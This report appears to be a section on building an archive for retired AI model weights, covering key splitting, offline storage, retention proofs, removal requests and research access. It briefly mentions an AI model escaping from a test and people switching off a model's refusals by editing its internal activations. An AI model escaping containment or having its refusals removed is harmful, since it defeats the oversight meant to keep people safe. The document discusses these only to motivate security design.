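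Software can divide a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. It is easiest to see in a case where any two of three holders can rebuild the key. If the key is 7, the software picks a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If three holders are required, the software uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

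Software Heritage already splits keys like this when it removes material from its archive. Software Heritage's *Recovery bundles* explains that a tool called swh-alter puts an encrypted copy in a "recovery bundle" before deleting anything. Staff can use the bundle to undo a mistake, or to keep material withdrawn from public view that a legal investigation might oblige them to preserve. The tool creates a new key for each bundle and splits it with Shamir's method. It then encrypts each share so that only its holder can open it, ideally with a small device that plugs into a computer. The example settings in Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.alter.cli* (2023) require one person from the legal group and one system administrator to open a bundle.

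A model archive could reuse much of this design, but it would have to fix some weaknesses. When swh-alter creates a bundle, it shows the complete key to the person running it. This does little harm at Software Heritage, since anyone who can run the tool can probably read the material anyway. With a closed model, it would let one member of the archive's staff open the bundle alone, which splitting the key is meant to prevent. The developer should create the key on its own machines and send each holder a share directly, so that the archive's staff never see the complete key.

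Holders also can't tell whether their shares are genuine. A developer that didn't want anyone to use its deposit could hand out false shares. The independent tester should therefore ask three holders to combine their shares on the developer's premises, decrypt the file there and compare its hash with the one from the launch. The developer already has the weights, so this test reveals nothing new to it.

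Software Heritage's holders work for it, so it can discipline any who cheat. A model archive would want its holders at separate institutions, perhaps a university library, a scientific academy and three other bodies in different countries, so that no court could order enough of them to cooperate and no funder could pressure all of them. The institutions would need contracts that oblige them to act when the model should be opened under the deposit agreement.

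With the earlier figures for theft, a thief has a 14.3% chance of copying the encrypted file from one of three sites. If each of five key holders also has a 5% chance of having a share stolen, the chance that at least three shares are stolen is about 0.12%. The chance that a thief gets both the file and enough shares to decrypt it is then about one in 6,000. The real risk would be higher, because a government that wanted the model would attack all the holders, probably with the same tools. Still, splitting the key reduces the risk of theft far more than removing a site would.

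But the key can also be lost. If each of the five holders has a 10% chance of losing its share over twenty years, the chance that at least three do is 0.86%, more than eight times the 0.1% chance of losing all three copies of the file. To reduce this risk, the archive can ask every holder once a year to show that its share still works, and issue new shares to all five if one is missing. The key would then be lost only if at least three holders lost their shares in the same year, and the risk over twenty years would fall to about 0.003%. Software Heritage has a procedure for issuing new shares when holders replace their devices.

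The encryption also has to last as long as a model stays sealed, which might be ten years or more for a closed model. A recovery bundle can have a much shorter life, and the one in Software Heritage's example expires after a year. A thief who copies the encrypted file today can keep it until someone can break the encryption, and re-encrypting the archive's copy won't protect the stolen one. The archive should therefore use encryption designed to resist quantum computers, starting with the first deposit.

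Splitting the key also makes deletion possible. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, nobody can read any copy of the file again, including copies that a thief has hidden. That would address much of Häggström's worry about a model that turns out to be extremely dangerous. But three holders could also destroy evidence this way, so they should destroy their shares only when the outside panel tells them to.

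None of this protects a model while it is running, because the chips need the decrypted weights. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they reach an approved chip would help, and the people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it among the top ten priorities in AI security. An archive can't rely on it yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

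### Keeping the disks offline

Neither a hacker nor an AI model that has escaped from a test can reach a disk that isn't connected to anything. Offline storage is also cheap. One 18-terabyte tape cartridge holds nine models of 2 terabytes each, so five cartridges would hold all 40 closed models in the sample budget.

Tapes and disks decay, and nobody notices until someone tries to read them. Once a year, two employees should take the tapes to a machine with no network connection and recalculate every hash. Reading 80 terabytes at 400 megabytes per second takes a little over two days. The main danger is that the two employees could copy the tapes during that time, but if the key is split, they would get only an encrypted file.

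### Proving that the archive still has the file

A developer or historian might reasonably ask how anyone outside the vault knows that the tapes aren't blank. Publishing the model's hash again each year proves nothing, because the archive could have written down the hash and lost the file. A proof of retention makes the custodian show randomly chosen pieces of the file instead:

1. At the time of deposit, the tester divides the encrypted 2-terabyte file into 500 million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. The tester then combines the hashes in pairs, and those results in pairs, until a single hash is left, and publishes it.
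2. Each year, a public source of random numbers picks 300 blocks. The custodian can't predict which ones.
3. The custodian publishes those blocks, plus the 29 hashes that connect each block to the published one.
4. Anyone can redo the calculation and see whether it leads to the published hash.

The answer is about 1.5 megabytes, small enough to email. It reveals nothing about the model because the blocks are encrypted. The custodian has to include the blocks themselves, because otherwise it could delete the model and answer using only the 500 million hashes, which fit in 16 gigabytes.

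If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, a single random check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a good block. The chance that *k* checks all miss the damage is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1% of the blocks are missing, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of detecting the damage. Another 300 checks raise it to 99.8%. A model ten times larger would need no more checks to detect the same fraction of missing blocks.

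Small losses are harder to find. If only 0.1% of the blocks are missing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of detecting the loss, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. A single bad block among 500 million would almost certainly go undetected. The archive can protect against small losses by adding 10% more blocks as spares, calculated so that the file can be rebuilt if up to about 9% of all the blocks are lost. The checks then only need to detect losses too large to repair, and 50 checks would do so more than 99% of the time.

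Even if a custodian passes every such proof, some problems could go undetected. A developer could deposit a file of zeros, so somebody has to test the model before it is sealed. Two custodians could secretly share one copy unless the developer encrypts each copy with a different key. A proof about the encrypted file also doesn't show that the key holders still have their shares of the key, so they need a separate yearly test.

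A company can prove it still has a model's weights without depositing them in an archive. Anthropic could publish such proofs for the eight models it retired in 2026 without making new copies, and outsiders would no longer have to take its word that it had kept them. The public would find out if the weights disappeared, but the proofs couldn't be used to recover them.

### Should a small archive hold the most dangerous models?

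There is a good case that the archive shouldn't hold models that can design weapons. The leading AI companies can spend far more on security than an archive will, and they are still at security level 3 or just below. A second copy would make theft more likely, and the people harmed by a stolen model would have had no say in the deposit. They would also gain little from it, since the developer already has the weights and a strong reason to keep them.

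Supporters of an archive can reply that the comparison with AI companies is misleading. A model on an encrypted tape in a bank vault, with the key divided among five institutions, may well be harder to steal than the same model on a company's working machines, so a thief would probably try the company first. Developers also go bankrupt and change owners, and a dangerous model could then pass to a buyer who protects it badly or deletes the only evidence of what it did.

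The reply is convincing for most retired models, but not for the most dangerous ones. Nobody has tested whether five libraries and academies can protect their shares against a foreign intelligence service for twenty years, and a failure would be irreversible. Better security at the archive also doesn't cancel the added risk, because the company's copy would still exist.

For those models, the archive should hold only the hash of the weights and ask the developer to prove each year that it still has them. The agreement could require the developer to deposit the encrypted weights once open-weight models have caught up. If the developer fails before then, the weights should go to a government facility that can meet level 4 or 5, and the archive should keep the hash so it can later check whether the government has kept the right file.

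## Giving access and handling requests for removal

Anyone can read Software Heritage's collection without an account, and the organisation tries hard never to delete anything from it. These are sensible defaults for public source code, though they have led to a painful dispute over developers' former names. A model archive also has to decide who can access its collection and when to remove material, as well as how people will run the models.

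### How people use Software Heritage

Visitors can browse the archive for free and download any version of a project. Software Heritage asks them to try the project's own site first, because the archive is slow to prepare downloads. It stores each file only once, so a program has to follow the links from a project's directories to every file and pack the files together. Downloading the full history of a huge project can take days. Small projects are easier, and Willison's *Downloading archived Git repositories from archive.softwareheritage.org* shows how to fetch one by copying its SWHID and requesting a bundle.

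Programs can also request material through Software Heritage's programming interface. Anonymous users get 120 requests an hour and registered users 1,200, according to GRNET, which runs the Greek mirror. At the higher rate, requesting all 30 billion files one at a time would take almost 3,000 years. About once a year, Software Heritage publishes a dataset for people who want to study the whole collection. It shows how files, commits and projects are connected, so a researcher can use it to find every project that contains a particular file. Software Heritage replaces developers' names and email addresses with codes in this dataset, but the programming interface shows the original names and addresses.

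Bulk users must not copy the archive for use elsewhere, and they must not send mass mail to developers or build profiles of them without their consent. Software Heritage can ban people who get around its limits, and it invites those who need higher limits to set up a mirror. Researchers who receive the full archive also agree to Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for using the archive data*, under which they should cite files by identifier and not pass on copies.

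Software Heritage's founders see sharing as a way to preserve code. The organisation quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wanted to save records by making enough copies to put them "beyond the reach of accident", rather than with "vaults and locks". According to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026), such copies benefit science because people can still check the code behind a published result without depending on a single provider.

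The founders want many copies, but only in institutions that have accepted the same obligations. A researcher's private copy might also protect the code against accidental loss, but it would still contain any personal data that Software Heritage later removed.

### How material leaves the archive

Software Heritage removes material that breaks copyright or data-protection law. Its *Content policy* requires people who request a removal to give their name, occupation, address, nationality, and date and place of birth. They must also explain the legal grounds and enclose any letter they sent to the person who published the code. American copyright law would let that person reply with a formal counter-notice, but French law has no such step.

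Some removal requests are dishonest. The owner of a program might release it under an open licence, switch to a closed one and then ask the archive to delete the open version. Others might ask it to delete code that somebody else wrote. Software Heritage therefore checks the original licence and whether the code is still online.

According to Software Heritage's *How to process takedown requests*, a data officer validates the request, management asks the technical staff to act on it, and a system administrator makes a recovery bundle and then deletes the files. If another project has started to use one of the deleted files by then, staff have to restore the bundle and begin again. While they process a request, staff can block the project's address so that the archive doesn't collect it again.

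During a test period, administrators are to save each bundle's secret key beside the bundle. This helps if a removal goes wrong, but it defeats the purpose of splitting the key. A model archive should practise on open models, where a mistake like this would do no harm.

When Software Heritage removes material, mirror operators hide their copies until they have decided, under their own country's law, whether to delete them too. Under the interim procedure in *Takedown notices on mirrors*, Software Heritage staff email the operators the project's address and the reason for the removal, but not the request itself, because sharing it would breach privacy. Software Heritage cites youtube-dl, a video-downloading program, as an example of why a removal in one place need not apply elsewhere. GitHub deleted the program, but Software Heritage would not have.

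Hiding material first also protects victims of harassment. Suppose somebody publishes a woman's home address in a software project, and she persuades Software Heritage to remove the project. Anyone who compares two of the yearly datasets can see which project is missing. If a mirror still shows it, the removal has helped a harasser find her address.

### Former names in old commits

A commit records its author's name and email address. Some developers later change their names, for example after a marriage or a gender transition, and don't want the old name shown publicly. In March 2024, a complaint from one of them reached the mailing list of Guix, the free-software project that Eure contributes to.

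Biscuolo (2024) quoted the complaint at length in *the right to rewrite history to rectify the past*, although he sided with the archive. The developer had corrected the name throughout their own project, including in every old commit, and wanted Software Heritage to correct its copy too. They relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. When this didn't work, they formally objected to the archive's use of their data and asked it to delete that data.

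The data protection officer refused because several people had written the code and released it under licences that allow copying, and because the archive's mission was to keep every version intact. The officer offered to display the developer's preferred name instead. The developer called this cosmetic. They wanted Software Heritage to change the data itself, and didn't trust the archive to look after the old name for ever. The developer also expected no help from CNIL, the French data protection authority, because they believed it was friendly with Inria.

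Software Heritage has a technical reason to resist correcting authors' names. A commit's hash depends partly on the author's name, so correcting one name would change the hashes of that commit and every later one in the project. Papers that cite the old identifiers (SWHIDs) would then refer to something the archive no longer had. When Eure raised the matter on the Guix mailing list, Courtès replied that any storage system designed never to overwrite data has the same problem.

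French law seems to favour the archive. In April 2022 Inria asked CNPEN, France's national committee for digital ethics, for advice on requests to change names retroactively. In *Ethical issues of retroactive name change in digital scientific documents* (2023), the committee distinguished between correcting a mistake and recording a later change. If a person changed their name in 2010, a 2005 document with the old name was accurate when written. The Conseil d'État had used this reasoning in April 2023, when it ruled that a former employer did not have to correct old documents about somebody who had changed their first name, surname and gender. The GDPR also limits the right to erasure for archives that serve the public interest. CNPEN recommended always keeping the original version.

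The court ruling is weaker support than it looks, because an employer's files are usually private, while Software Heritage shows its commits to everyone. CNPEN itself warned that a visible link between old and new names can endanger people in some countries. The committee heard from the archive's director, CNIL and the publisher Elsevier, among others, but from no organisation that represents people who have changed their names. A founder should ask a lawyer about rulings since 2023.

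Many scientific publishers follow nearly the opposite rule. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, wants publishers to remove every instance of an author's former name from their records. COPE's *High level principles for name changes in publishing* argues against asking for legal proof of a name change, since many transgender people cannot get it. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes computing research, makes a reasonable compromise by showing readers the corrected paper and keeping the original for people with a good reason to see it, such as a subpoena.

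Software Heritage has moved towards this compromise. In April 2024 Eure called the old procedure "opaque, difficult, and undocumented", but welcomed the archive's progress in improving it. Software Heritage now says that if the developer has corrected the main copy of the code, it can archive the new version and remove the old one. If the main copy can't be corrected, it can hide the old content or replace names when people view it. But in its GDPR notice, Software Heritage still says that it cannot alter or delete anything in the development history, so somebody preparing a request would struggle to know which statement applies.

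The system for replacing names also has gaps. According to Software Heritage's *Alterations of the Software Architecture Archive*, a database matches email addresses with new names, and the public site shows the new name in commits and releases. The system does not change names inside files, such as copyright notices, and the original commit stays in storage. A downloaded history with a replaced name no longer matches its hashes, so some downloads fail.

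### Preparing for removal requests about models

Inria asked for ethical advice almost six years after it launched Software Heritage. By then the archive had copied a vast number of commits containing names, and any complete remedy would have caused harm. A model archive should decide how it will handle removals before it accepts its first file.

The archive can start by keeping names out of anything it hashes. CNPEN preferred a system in which documents identify people by a meaningless number, and software looks up each person's current name when someone opens the document. The committee accepted that this might be impossible for documents already in circulation. A new archive could use such a system in its own catalogue from the first entry, so that changing a name would not alter any hash.

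Personal data is harder to remove from a model's weights than from a document. A model may have memorised somebody's telephone number in training, but staff can't find the number in the file and delete it. Retraining the model to forget the number would produce a different model. The archive can instead filter the model's answers when people use it on the archive's machines, stop offering the file for download, or destroy the file.

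The table gives a starting point for a removal procedure. The panel is the outside panel from the sample mandate.

| Complaint | Immediate step | Who decides | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor has a new name | Show the new name | Staff | The original stays in restricted storage |
| A model reveals private data | Filter its answers and pause downloads | Data protection officer, with appeal to the panel | The filter stays and the file is unchanged |
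| A model infringes copyright | Record the claim and warn users | The archive's lawyer, or a court | Restricted access, or deletion if a court orders it |
| Somebody uploaded stolen weights | Stop all access | The panel | Deletion, with the hash kept as a record |
| A model is unexpectedly dangerous | Stop all access | The panel | A sealed copy, or destruction in extreme cases |

The archive should ask for more proof when a step is harder to undo. A name on a web page is easy to change back, so a person who asks to change theirs should only have to show that they control the old email address. A developer that wants a model destroyed should have to give the panel convincing evidence. The archive should also ask its mirrors to hide a model before it announces the removal, or people will learn from the announcement which model to look for on the mirrors.

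### Running an old model

*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) complains that researchers tend to lose interest in a model as soon as a better one appears, even if millions of people still use it. The paper argues that a single model deserves the attention that Brenda Milner gave to H.M., a patient she studied for over fifty years, whose case showed which part of the brain lays down memories. It points out that mechanisms researchers found in GPT-2 still help to explain GPT-4, while the tests GPT-2 had mastered by 2019 do not. Researchers need a model that runs to do this kind of work.

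The first obstacle is that the code that runs a model depends on particular versions of other programs, which depend on particular chips. The archive should save all of this software together when it receives the model. Once the old chips are no longer available, engineers will have to adapt the code to new ones. They can then repeat the 200 questions that the independent tester asked when the model was deposited. Small differences in the answers are normal because chips round numbers differently, but large ones would suggest a mistake in the new code.

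The second obstacle is memory. A model with 2 terabytes of weights needs at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Together they hold 2,112 gigabytes, which leaves only about 5% for everything else, including the intermediate results a running model stores for each conversation. If accelerators come in machines of eight, the archive would need two machines, with 3,072 gigabytes in total.

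Rounding the weights to one byte each would halve the size of the file, so six accelerators could hold it. The rounded version would be good enough for teaching, but an investigator should use the full version because rounding might change the answer in dispute.

The archive doesn't have to keep all its models ready to run. Reading 2 terabytes from a tape at 400 megabytes per second takes less than an hour and a half, so researchers could book a machine for a week, as astronomers book a telescope. The archive would also need engineers who can work with old software, so the sample budget includes four more employees for an archive that runs models.

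Most universities can't do this on their own. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) estimates that models become too difficult for most academics to study at about 100 billion weights, even if anyone may download them. The model in this example is ten times that size.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
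| Open download | Anything, on their own machines | Nobody can take the model back | Published models |
| Structured access | Run and probe the model remotely | Users may still obtain dangerous answers | Large published models and some retired closed ones |
| Supervised room | Study the model on a machine with no network connection | Travel, and few places | Closed models that still contain trade secrets |
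| Sealed deposit | Nothing until the agreed conditions are met | Nobody learns anything in the meantime | Closed models whose developers refuse any other access |

Open download gives researchers the most freedom and adds little risk for models that are already public, but it cannot be undone. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that people used to make sexual abuse images of children. Its developer, Stability AI, had no practical way to stop them because so many people had copies.

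A supervised room works like the rooms where some statistics offices let researchers study confidential records. Visitors leave their phones outside, and staff check any notes or results before visitors take them out of the building. A room with one machine might serve only a few dozen projects a year, but a developer could watch how the archive runs it before agreeing to more open access.

Access to a model can change as the model ages. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers open their models gradually, as evidence shows that the risks are manageable. An archive could do the same with a closed model, starting with a sealed deposit, then allowing supervised visits, and later structured access. Open download should come last, and the archive should check what people can already do with open-weight models before each step.

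### Structured access at the National Deep Inference Fabric

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that lets people study a large model without having a copy of it. Its users can see and change the calculations that produce the model's answers, whereas ordinary customers of an AI company see only the answers.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Suppose an investigator wants to know why an old chatbot gave a family dangerous medical advice:

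1. On an ordinary computer, the investigator writes a short program that asks a harmless version of the family's question and saves the numbers from layer 40. NNsight, the programming tool that goes with NDIF, sends these instructions to the machine that holds the model.
2. That machine runs the model, copies the numbers at layer 40 and returns only what the investigator asked to save.
3. The investigator sends the family's original question, with an instruction to replace a small part of layer 40's numbers with the saved ones.
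4. If the dangerous advice disappears, that part of the layer probably helped to cause it. If not, the investigator tries another part.

The investigator can also ask for a gradient, which shows how much a small change in each number would affect the answer and so narrows down where to look. Several people can use the same loaded model at once, so each pays far less than a private machine would cost.

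The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, initially to let academics experiment on large open models. In 2024 Bau said NDIF would serve a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up 810 gigabytes and needs at least five of the accelerators in the earlier example. A founder who wants to work with NDIF should ask which models it serves now and how long it will keep serving them. A service for active researchers has good reason to replace old models with new ones, which an archive must not do.

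Bau describes NDIF as a neutral host. It does not compete with developers, but it depends on one government's science budget, so it would not be a neutral custodian for a Chinese company's secret weights. This hardly matters for open models. The archive could keep the files permanently and lend copies to NDIF or a similar service in another country, so the archive would not need to buy its own machines.

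Closed models would be harder to handle, but Bau hopes to include them later, protected by a limit on outgoing data like the one in the draft SL5 standard. The limit has to apply to the total downloaded by all users. If each account could download a gigabyte a day, a thief would need five and a half years to copy 2 terabytes with one account, but only 20 days with a hundred.

A download limit also doesn't stop people from misusing the model. Someone who can change its internal numbers may be able to switch off its refusals and get harmful instructions short enough to fit on a single page. A competitor could collect the model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. Structured access therefore protects the file better than it protects the public, and the archive still has to decide whom to let in.

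### Who chooses the researchers?

Software Heritage has to vet very few of its users. It asks people who want to use its hosted graph service to describe their project, and everyone else can browse without applying. An archive of open models could offer downloads almost as freely and require a short application only for time on an expensive machine.

For closed models, a small committee of scientists and librarians should decide who gets access. None should work for the depositor or its competitors. Staff would first confirm the applicant's identity and employer. The committee would then ask whether the project needs this model, whether the applicant can keep it confidential, and whether the work could hurt anyone. Thirty days should be enough for a decision. Applicants shouldn't need a university post, because a journalist or an expert witness for a family in a lawsuit may have the best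 reason to examine the model.

Depositors will also want a say in who gets access. Suppose a scientist who has published papers about bad medical advice from a company's chatbots applies to study one that the company has retired. The company objects that she is biased. Its argument is fair, because it deposited the model voluntarily and a hostile researcher could go through thousands of answers, publish the worst and ignore the rest. If developers can't keep such researchers out, some developers won't deposit their models.

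The archive should let depositors object to a researcher's application for access, but not veto it. A company that could choose its examiners could pick friendly researchers, who have less reason to look for faults, and gain credibility it hadn't earned. If a researcher misrepresents a model, others can repeat the work on the same file and say so. Depositors could object if an applicant works for a competitor, has broken an access agreement before or poses a specific security risk, but not because the applicant has criticized the company. A committee would decide, and the archive would publish the number of objections each year.

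The company could also read the scientist's paper thirty days before publication and ask her to remove trade secrets, but not to change her conclusions. If it still insisted on a veto, the archive could offer a later opening date instead. A delay would apply to friendly and critical researchers alike, so the company couldn't use it to choose who examines its model.

### Are sealed copies worth keeping?

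Internet Archive Switzerland, which also plans to archive AI models, rejects "dark archives", collections that nobody may see, because "history should not be hidden". It says this in *Endangered Archives* (2026), its plan to rescue records from war, instability and natural disasters. The foundation wants to keep copies safe in Switzerland and work with other Internet Archives to make them available. It was writing about cultural and historical records, but the principle would be awkward for any archive that accepts sealed models.

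There are good practical reasons for the principle. Readers notice missing pages and wrong labels, but a mistake in a sealed file may go unnoticed until the people who could have fixed it have died. The budget for a collection without users is also hard to justify. AI models add the danger that a company will advertise its deposit as a sign of openness while nobody outside can examine the model.

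The case for sealed copies is that they preserve weights nobody could recreate, and people can open them later. Even Software Heritage has a small dark archive, since its recovery bundles hold material it has withdrawn from public view. CNPEN likewise recommended keeping all original documents and studying how to restrict access to them.

Which side is right depends largely on what the owner would do if the archive refused a closed deposit. A library in a war zone needs help, so its rescuers can reasonably insist on public access. Anthropic can store its retired models itself for very little money. If an archive accepted only open deposits, the company would probably keep its weights to itself, and there would be no public access and no second copy.

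A sealed copy of a closed model is better than none, provided the agreement sets an opening date and the archive lists the model publicly and proves each year that it still has the file. The archive could also ask the developer to allow researchers' questions during the sealed years. The independent tester would put the questions to the model on the developer's own machines, and the archive would publish the answers. The developer would not have to give anyone else access to the weights.
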